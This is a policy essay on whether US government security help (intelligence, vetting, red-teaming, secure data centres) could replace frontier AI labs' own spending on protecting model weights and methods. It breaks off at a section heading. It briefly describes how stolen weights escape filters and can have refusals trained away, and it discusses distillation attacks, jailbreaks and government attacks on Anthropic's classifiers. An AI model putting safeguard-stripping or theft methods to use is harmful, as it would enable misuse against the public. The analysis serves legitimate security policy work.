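# Can Government Security Help Replace Security Spending by Frontier AI Companies?

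## What frontier AI companies must protect, and from whom

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They hold files and research that foreign intelligence services have reason to want. A theft could hurt many people outside the company, since whoever stole a model that can find flaws in software or help design a pathogen could use it for those purposes. Companies are used to defending against ordinary criminals, but keeping out the intelligence service of a large state is much harder, and some of the means for it, such as secret intelligence about the attackers, belong to governments. This raises the question of whether governments could carry the burden, so that the labs need not spend heavily on their own security.

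### What a thief could take

The most valuable single item is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The standard work on guarding them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues wrote for the American research organisation RAND after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier labs and six government specialists in information security. It singles out the weights because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model, which are computing power, training data and refinements of method. A thief with a copy also needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. Weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training one. As of 2024, training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly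 $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model was estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, the sum spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy.

A thief who steals a model's weights also escapes its safeguards. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate filters, called classifiers, that monitor traffic and block some of it. The filters sit on the company's servers, so a stolen copy comes without them. Further training can then remove the refusals, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of an industry task force on protection against states. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's public model Fable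 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but runs behind broader filters. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, because it is so good at hacking. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too, and no company can recall a stolen copy.

Training methods are worth stealing because they let a rival build its own models more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to the RAND report on weights, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A lab can confine terabytes of weights to a few servers and set an outbound transfer limit, which caps how much data can leave those servers in a given time. Such a limit does not stop the theft of an idea that fits in a few lines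 of code or a remark over dinner, and that is already on laptops, in chat logs and in researchers' heads. Specialists consulted for the paper rated human routes, such as careless talk and the recruitment of staff, as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

Labs also run models that they never sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic made heavy use of an unreleased model for coding and other internal work, and had no plans to release it. Some internal models are more dangerous than the public ones by design. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the labs' defences, lists versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Secrecy probably makes an unreleased model more appealing to a foreign intelligence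 service. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US commission on China, Lohn (2026) noted that China could not try out an earlier Mythos model and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn added that the labs hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which any hacker would want.

Distillation copies some of a model's ability without a break-in or access to the weights. A rival asks the model a great many questions through the normal service and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic counts such an attack as a success if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and yields a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking and biology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet have accused Chinese developers of the practice, and Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether American law forbids it. Anthropic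 expects stealing the weights to become comparatively more attractive as it closes off distillation and other ways of getting at a model's abilities.

An intruder who steals nothing can still do harm by corrupting the training data or the model. Thiergart expects the incentive for such sabotage to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the AI research, because a lab that then loses a few weeks might never catch up.

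### The attackers, and RAND's five levels

Many hackers go after easy targets. An insider (an employee, contractor or other person with legitimate access who steals, leaks or sabotages) is already past most of the defences, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A state attacker, meaning a government intelligence or military service or a group working for one, can recruit insiders, place its own candidates in jobs, extort staff, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the buyer. It can also use the same software flaw against many targets. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to find or buy. A state that already owns one would spend far less than that on its next break-in. RAND catalogued 38 methods of attack, including eight that probably only state attackers could use.

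How badly any given state wants the weights is less clear. Lohn describes China's motives as mixed. Its government blocks American AI services, and its companies compete by offering cheap, freely available models that have tended to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. A country with that strategy has less need for the best American model. But in Lohn's view, the best models have begun to give a practical advantage in hacking.

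RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; security reviews by outsiders |
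| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Outbound transfer limits built into the hardware; chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access |

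Each level includes all the measures below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. From SL4 upwards, a lab can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. SL4 is meant to defend against the kind of operation that the top services can run more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 against the handful that the strongest states prioritise. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

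RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5, the top two levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, and about outbound transfer limits, which some considered incredibly useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous to normal work. The case for a government role is strongest if the truth lies between the extremes, because a lab could protect itself with measures that a well-run company could buy today if the most optimistic experts are right, and even government help would not save it if the most pessimistic are right.

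### Where the labs stand

Most published statements of a lab's security level are guesses by outsiders. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs at roughly SL3. According to the essay, Anthropic has adopted one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run. It also limits outbound transfers at the network level, whereas SL4 calls for a limit in hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

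Anthropic's own account is more informative, partly because it is unflattering. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that can combine flaws nobody else has found. It said no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher bar of stopping them, though it knows its own security better than its competitors'. Since RAND's SL3 covers insiders, even "roughly SL3" may be generous. The aim has changed little since 2025, when Anthropic described its security measures as protecting the weights against non-state attackers. Yet the company's 2026 safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, as the commentator thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

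The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security upgrades, "a strong majority" of which the company aims to complete by July 1, 2027. Anthropic has also built prototypes of its main research systems on isolated networks, which SL5 requires, mostly to find out how much this isolation would slow its researchers down. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models on them in the near future, though it had not focused on physical security to match. The roadmap also calls it plausible that Anthropic's systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before the deadline for the upgrades.

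Frontier AI companies' security commitments are mostly voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that 11 companies' policies cover the security of model weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier AI safety policies in 2025, and reported that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices law.

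### Known thefts and leaks

As of early December 2026, no lab or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker broke in and stole a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. The weights of a Meta language model spread online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed close to GPT-4. RAND counted these leaks as one certain case, and arguably two, of a developer permanently losing control of a model that was among the leading ones at the time.

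The other known incidents involve information or access. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private details about its technology. According to Thiergart, a Google engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The following month the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the key let them use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models at the time, for roughly two weeks. They could query the model, but nobody took its weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

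None of these incidents required a state's resources, which is some evidence that basic lapses are still a large part of the problem. States may also have attacked these companies, and succeeded, without the public knowing. RAND observed that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public.

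### What counts as security investment

Security investment includes salaries, special hardware, guarded buildings and the research that a lab gives up. At SL4 and above, the lost research may well be the largest of these. Researchers wait for approval before they run an experiment, cannot use some of their usual tools, and learn less about what their colleagues have found. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting training methods at the higher levels could mean limits on travel and communication. They expect this to strain daily work more than protecting weights does, because the secrets are spread across people and conversations. Skilled staff also have limited time. In May 2026, Anthropic delayed its isolated-network prototypes by more than four months because it wanted the same resources for its general upgrades.

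The claim that government security can replace company spending could mean three things. In the strongest version, the state handles all security beyond the ordinary precautions of any software firm. In a more modest version, the state takes over particular jobs, such as vetting staff or hunting for intruders, and the lab saves what it would have spent on them. In the third, the state supplies only what a lab cannot get for itself at any price. The lab's own costs may then not fall at all, and they could rise if it has to rebuild its systems to use the help.

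## The argument that the state could protect the labs instead

Hardly anyone argues in print that a frontier lab can save its money because the government will keep foreign spies out. But most of the steps towards that conclusion have serious defenders, and in its best form the argument runs like this:

1. The most dangerous thieves are state attackers.
2. No company can stop the best of them on its own.
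3. Much of the harm from a theft falls on the country, and only some of it on the company.
4. The state has the skills to stop such thieves and a strong motive to use them.
5. Heavy security spending by a lab is therefore either wasted, because the attackers who matter most will get through anyway, or premature, because the state will step in once the stakes are clear.

### Who holds the premises

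The first two premises have the widest support. RAND designed its top two security levels around state attackers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in a widely read June 2024 manifesto on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task). He cited a security expert who thought that China would probably get the weights if it made stealing them its top priority, even after a crash security programme by the company. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the odds below 10 percent. Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from their firm Gladstone AI, and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. Most of their sources are anonymous and the public text has many redactions,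 so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

On the third premise, Aschenbrenner gives the example of security measures that slow a lab's research by 10 percent. They might put that lab at a disadvantage to its rivals, but the country would gain if every lab accepted them, because China would otherwise get the research. Harris and Harris add that Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies do not, so a lab's advance could reach the Chinese military before the American one.

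The fourth premise is less certain, mainly because the government's motive is in doubt. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, considers whether to merge the labs' work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work). Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that the American government will be able and willing to provide strong security for several projects, or to require it of them. Anthropic (2026) was more pessimistic in February, when it wrote that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. But Anthropic was writing about AI safety in general, and a government that cares mostly about staying ahead of China still has a reason to stop China from stealing models.

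None of these writers concludes that the state could protect the labs instead. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want the labs to tighten their security at once. The closest thing to an endorsement is a former OpenAI researcher's guess about the company's motives, made in an interview with Harris and Harris. The researcher, who stressed that it was only a guess, thought the company's leaders expect at most a light punishment from the government for bad security, but expect to lose their power if they fall behind in the race. Even if that is right, the company is relying on the government to be lenient, not to protect it.

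### Why "not alone" does not mean "not at all"

If premise 2 is right, a company's own effort is not enough. But the conclusion also requires that this effort make little difference once the state is involved. RAND's scale gives reason to doubt that because its levels are cumulative, so government help that lifts a lab from SL4 to SL5 helps only a lab that has reached SL4.

The value of the company's effort depends on how its defences combine with the state's. Suppose a thief can try two independent routes, one that only the state can close and one that only the company can close, and each works half the time. The thief then has a 75 percent chance of getting in by at least one of them. If the company cuts the thief's chance on its own route to 10 percent, the overall chance falls to 55 percent, a drop of 20 percentage points. If the state has already cut the chance on its route to 10 percent,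 the same effort by the company lowers the overall chance from 55 percent to 19 percent, a drop of 36 points. State help is a complement in this case because it makes the company's spending more valuable.

The result reverses if the thief has to beat both defences one after the other. The company's effort then cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points without state help (from 25 percent to 5) but by only 4 points with it (from 5 percent to 1), so state help is a substitute for the company's effort. Real defences are a mixture of the two cases, but an employee who copies files from inside the building never meets the state's defences against foreign hackers, and that looks much more like the case of separate routes.

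It is also too strong to call a lab's security spending "wasted" because it cannot stop every state operation. A lab at SL4 would force a leading intelligence service to use one of its few top-priority operations. It would also keep out criminals and weaker states, who could do great damage with a stolen model.

Harris and Harris give an example of how state and company efforts can combine. They toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators, who worked out how to disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months at a cost of $20,000 to $30,000. This would be sabotage, not theft, but it might force the owner to move its work somewhere less secure. The operators, whom the state had trained, found the flaw in a single visit. The fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which the owner could easily pay, and somebody has to install it at the site.

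As for "premature", waiting makes sense only if the state could start late and still finish in time. An AI security expert told Harris and Harris in 2025 that SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres. On that estimate, a lab that started on SL4 today would finish in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Aschenbrenner argued that waiting would also slow research more, because extreme measures would be imposed all at once instead of built up gradually.

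### The state covers only the strongest attackers

The argument has three versions, which differ in how much of the security work they leave to the company. In the most modest, the state takes on only the defense against top-priority operations by the most capable intelligence services. The main support for this version is RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Anthropic quoted both phrases in February 2026 to help explain why it was rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks.

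Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. It originally required the company to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a certain level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic reached the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, but had left the higher levels largely undefined. It hoped that by the time they mattered, governments would see the danger and help coordinate defences that no single company could manage.

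By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that this was not happening. Its tests of dangerous capabilities gave ambiguous results, which weakened the public case. The political climate was hostile to regulation, and the requirements at the higher levels were very hard for one company to meet alone. Anthropic said it could have made those requirements easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Instead it separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

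Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this separation. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. The parts that bear on theft and insiders look like this:

| What the AI can do | Recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
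| Replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Security roughly at SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider range of uses |
| Fully automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on all insiders, up to the chief executive | Ambitious research projects on security; logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats |

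Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It has revised the policy four times since February without promising to meet SL4.

RAND's statement justifies less of this than it might seem to, because the sentence Anthropic quoted is about SL5, while Anthropic declined to promise SL4. The company used the quotation to illustrate how hard the higher levels are to reach, but its main reason for declining was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to build defences while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

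Anthropic's proposed remedies also fit that reason. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match them. It thinks the best way to carry out the recommendations is probably for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. So it mainly wants government to provide a rule that binds everyone, which would leave most of the work and cost with the companies.

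Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, think the change weakens future security commitments but not the protections already in place. They point out that the old promise was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, in which case it would press the American government to regulate. The new policy instead starts from a lower standard that can rise. Williams and Freund came to think the greater candour was an improvement on balance, but that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

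An earlier retreat had a different explanation. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It said that its models did not yet warrant such protection, because the main danger was that many people would get hold of an unguarded model, and a jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause that. Neither retreat was based on a promise of government protection.

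### The state secures private companies

In the second version, the companies stay private and the government does most of the security work. Davidson and Hadshar come closest to this when they suggest that the government might "provide or mandate" strong security for several projects. A company may save money if the government provides the security, but it has to pay for security that the government mandates. Forethought suggests that companies might well meet very high standards because the rewards for staying in business are so large.

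In a later discussion of the note, Hadshar expected that the government could bring two to five projects to SL4, and maybe to SL5. Hadshar was replying to a commenter who thought that several projects would never be nearly as secure as one, because overall security would be that of the weakest project. Hadshar answered that the projects do not have to match a single project's security, as long as each is secure enough for the risks involved.

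The commenter still has a point where the labs' models are about equally good, since a thief needs only one of them. If each lab had an independent 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft would be 19 percent with two labs and 41 percent with five. Each of the five labs would need to be considerably more secure than a single project to provide the same overall protection.

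The estimate is a considered guess. Hadshar gave no calculation for it, and where the research note discusses the government's ability to secure several projects, it says its authors are "not experts here". The estimate also doesn't show how much the companies could stop spending, because a lab could reach SL4 with government help and still do most of the work itself. Capacity for two to five projects may also be too little. Not all of the 12 companies with recent frontier safety policies are American or at the very front, but the government might still have to choose which to protect, and the companies it left out would need their own defences.

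Harris and Harris also want the government heavily involved with private labs. They propose that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, work directly with every frontier lab on its cyber defences. But they want private security specialists to work alongside it, and industry to lead the development of tools that make high-security research less cumbersome, possibly with a government subsidy.

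### The state takes over development

In the third version, the government runs the development of advanced AI, or merges the labs into a single project under its supervision. Private security budgets would then shrink or disappear, at least for the most capable models.

Aschenbrenner argued that the state could protect the labs because it has powers and experience that companies lack. It can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard a data centre like a military base, and its agencies know how state attackers work. He expected a secure project to need isolated data centres for running models as well as training them, and researchers to have to work in sealed rooms like those governments use for classified material. He conceded that the government's own security record is imperfect.

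In the same manifesto, Aschenbrenner thought the companies could probably defend themselves against ordinary economic espionage. He pointed to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. He expected government help to become essential as China put more effort into spying. On this view, a lab should start improving its own security immediately and bring in the state as the threat grows.

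Harris and Harris concluded that a national project would in practice have to be a public-private partnership, partly because of the cost. They expected the largest data-centre companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. They therefore proposed that private investors pay to make the AI more capable, in return for some of the profits, and that the government pay for security, control of the AI and oversight, which investors have little incentive to fund. This is probably the closest thing to a detailed proposal for replacing private security spending with public money.

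Another reason for a partnership is that most of the energy, defence and national security specialists the Harrises consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. The Harrises would limit the government's role to high-level supervision and to close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command. They also insist that the existing labs need excellent security whether or not a national project starts.

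Forethought finds that a single project might be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more resources than any one of several projects, and access to the government's best security. But the risk depends on total size as well as the number of projects, because every extra person or building gives a spy another opening. Hadshar gave the example of three labs with 100 employees each. If the government merged them and then expanded the project to beat China, it might end up with 1,000 people to watch instead of 300.

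A national project could also provoke more serious attacks, and sooner. It would show China that the United States regards advanced AI as decisive, and China might then prioritise stealing the models before the new defences were ready. Davidson and Hadshar could not say whether this would outweigh the stronger protection. They thought centralising was more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. Their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

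Some commenters thought the authors had made the wrong comparison. One argued that they should compare projects at the same level of capability, not at the same date. A merged project might have a better model in a given year, and so be a more attractive target, but separate labs would become equally attractive when they caught up. Hadshar admitted to some confusion on this point and acknowledged that an earlier theft might matter less because the stolen model would be weaker, but still thought a national project would give China more reason to steal a model of the same quality, because of what the project would signal about American intentions. This seems plausible, though the effect would be smaller if China already treats the labs as priority targets, as the Harrises believe.

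Another commenter expected the government to take control of the labs without merging them, using legal powers it already has. That would avoid some of the problems of a single project, but the government would again have several sites to defend.

Under any of these arrangements, the state would still depend on how well the labs had protected their secrets beforehand. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single improvement in method can make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. The labs are developing such methods now, and a later national project would need them. If China obtains them before then, the government cannot make them secret again by taking over the company.

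## What governments can supply that companies cannot

How much a lab could save depends on what the state can provide. The fullest official list of American help is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5. It gives the National Security Agency (NSA), the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of war and energy 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint exercises in which specialists test a lab's systems by attacking them, help with vetting staff, research that companies cannot do alone, better protection for data centres, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors already get. The memorandum does not entitle any company to this help. Agencies choose what to offer,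 companies choose whether to accept it, and funding depends on Congress.

The 120 days ended on October 3. On December 8, Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* that the NSA had confirmed it was working with the labs. The agency said foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". It gave no details about the help it provides, so the labs may be getting most of the items on the list or very few.

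Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report on model weights, has proposed something much bigger. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls on the White House to coordinate a national programme over two to three years, so that the tools for SL5 exist before anybody urgently needs them. Government agencies could use the tools on models they receive from companies, or the companies could adopt them, whether by choice, for a reward or under a legal requirement. The programme has five areas:

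| Area | Proposed government work | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that labs rely on; develop tools to rewrite unsafe code and prove that programs are correct | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Release technology that resists tampering; fund more secure chips; trace the supply chain | DARPA, National Science Foundation, Commerce |
| Staff | Design background screening; advise on access controls | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
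| Buildings | Study, test and then build SL5 data centres | Defense, Energy, CAISI |
| Operations | Stage attacks on AI systems as a test; collect and share intelligence about threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

CISA is the civilian agency for cyber defence, DARPA funds advanced military research, and CAISI is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. The only cost Nevo gives is tens of billions of dollars for the full-scale data centres.

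Feldman, Xiao and Dagher also call for presidential action in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 2026). They argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. That would save the companies money only if the government did the work or paid for it.

### Intelligence about the attackers

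A lab can study the intruders it finds on its own network. An intelligence service can also intercept their messages, recruit informants among them and watch the same hackers attack other targets, so it may learn of an operation before it starts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists such intelligence among the things the American government is especially well suited to provide. But some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal its source. CSET suggests that agencies can still pass on what they have learned from running their own secure sites. That advice is useful, but it is closer to what a company could buy from a good consultant.

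To receive classified warnings, a lab needs employees with security clearances and usually an approved room for reading the material. It also needs people who can act on a warning. Suppose the NSA tells a lab that a Chinese group is breaking into companies through a certain type of network device. The lab needs an accurate list of its equipment and a year of logs to check whether the group has already been inside its network. Government intelligence might replace some of the commercial reports on hackers that a lab buys, but it mostly complements the lab's own security spending by making its monitoring more valuable.

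The labs must supply information too. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in the national security outlet The Cipher Brief, warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about the labs' unreleased models than American leaders do. Agencies can hardly decide which models deserve protection if they don't know the models exist. The article proposes a lead agency for the sector, classified briefings like those for critical infrastructure, and a centre through which companies could share warnings with one another and with the government. CSET and a bipartisan group of senators have also raised the idea of such a centre.

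The most visible American warning so far is about distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory accusing six China-based AI companies of large-scale campaigns to extract abilities from American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the targets were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

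An accusation from three security agencies carries more diplomatic weight than one from a competitor, and it could be a step toward sanctions. But it does little to stop distillation campaigns directly. These campaigns use ordinary customer accounts, which the labs manage, so the labs have to spot and close the suspicious ones. The government can help by finding out who is behind those accounts.

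The intelligence agencies also have other work to do on AI. In NSPM-11, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection on foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. That would show how good China's models are, which is a different question from who is trying to steal from American labs. To find out who the thieves are, Nevo wants a dedicated programme that issues regular and emergency reports, and faster clearances so that key people in the industry can read them.

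### Vetting staff and catching spies

Governments have their clearest advantage over companies in vetting staff, because private employers lack the information and legal powers to do it well. An American company can call an applicant's references, check qualifications, and buy a background report covering criminal and financial records. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the applicant's written permission for the report, and the company must show it to the applicant before rejecting them because of it. Another federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. The checks a company can run are unlikely to expose an applicant prepared by a foreign intelligence service, who will have real qualifications and no criminal record.

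Discrimination law matters at least as much. A lab worried about Chinese espionage cannot legally turn away everyone with Chinese ancestry, and doing so would be unfair to the great majority who have done nothing wrong. Federal law also limits an employer's freedom to prefer citizens over some other legal residents, unless a statute, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. The government can therefore allow a company to restrict jobs to citizens by imposing such a requirement, but the company cannot create this exception itself.

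A clearance investigation goes much further than a private background check. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts and travel, debts, and drug use. Lying on it is a federal crime. Investigators can interview former colleagues and neighbours, and they can compare the answers with FBI and intelligence files. That comparison is probably the most valuable part, because only the government has those files. A name that means nothing to a recruiter may belong to a known contact of a foreign intelligence officer. Automated checks continue after hiring, and some agencies also use lie detectors.

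A lab can't get security clearances for its staff on its own. Clearances exist to control access to classified information, and a commercial model's weights are not classified. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the applicant, who normally has to be an American citizen, and many of the labs' researchers are not. The process can also take months, which is a problem when companies are competing fiercely for a small number of people.

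Nevo therefore proposes that CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most applicants for clearances, design a separate screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. This might require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo sees the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The White House offers only "assisting with personnel vetting" and does not specify who would qualify or which records the agencies would check. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), reported that the government was considering whether to impose a stricter rule requiring clearances for sensitive work on AI and cryptography.

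Vetting is also one of the forms of help that come closest to replacing a company's own effort. If 1,000 people can reach a lab's weights, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign service, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 percent. Vetting that catches nine out of ten such people would cut this to about 10 percent. The lab could get the same result without government help by limiting access to 100 people, and doing both would cut the chance to about 1 percent. Limiting access lowers the risk by 54 percentage points without vetting but by only about 9 points with it, so on these figures vetting is a substitute for limiting access.

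The figures are invented, and they leave out a lot. A foreign intelligence service can recruit or blackmail an employee years after they pass a background investigation. A hacker can steal an honest employee's password. A lab with well-vetted staff could relax some of its rules about who may see what but would still need nearly all of its defences against outsiders. And if the new rules exclude good researchers or keep them waiting, the company could easily lose more than it saves on background checks.

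Counterintelligence also requires both government powers and company cooperation. A lab that suspects an employee can search its own systems and dismiss the person. The FBI can tap the suspect's phone with a court order, follow the suspect to a meeting and find out who else is involved. But it will probably depend on the company for the first tip and for records of what the suspect copied. It may also ask the company to keep the suspect in their job while agents investigate, and to monitor them closely without revealing the investigation. Nevo wants clear procedures for staff who notice something suspicious or receive threats, and suggests that people who could undermine a system's security on their own may one day need special protection.

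### Testing by people who know how states attack

Companies already pay outside specialists to try to break into their systems. Nevo thinks these specialists cannot replicate the advanced techniques of state services, and proposes that the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command, the military's force for computer network operations, attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. The agencies would use software flaws that the makers don't know about, enter buildings, deceive employees, and log in with an insider's credentials to see how much a rogue employee could take. The systems' owners would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

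Such a test could replace a commercial one, but it would probably raise the company's total spending, because better attackers find more weaknesses to fix. An agency that uses a secret software flaw in the test risks exposing it, and a lab that learns of the flaw will want the software's maker to fix it. Agencies may therefore be reluctant to use their best methods, which would make the test easier to withstand than a real attack.

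Most of the government testing that the public knows about doesn't measure how easily a model could be stolen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, explains in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the order also provides for a classified test of how well models can hack. Developers can volunteer to share models before release. These tests can show how dangerous a stolen model would be.

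CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested Anthropic's safeguards against misuse. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how both institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers that guard the company's models, before and after release, and found a range of weaknesses. One method of attack exposed such a general problem that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching the single flaw. This shows that government testers can find weaknesses a capable company has missed. But someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so this testing does little to protect against theft.

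The testing also required a lot from Anthropic, which gave the testers early prototypes, versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents on known weaknesses, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The teams were in touch every day during critical periods. A test of a lab's defences against theft would presumably need at least as much from the lab, and the people best able to help the testers are often the ones who would otherwise be strengthening those defences. Each new group with access to an unprotected model is also another that a foreign intelligence service could target.

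### Secure hardware and buildings

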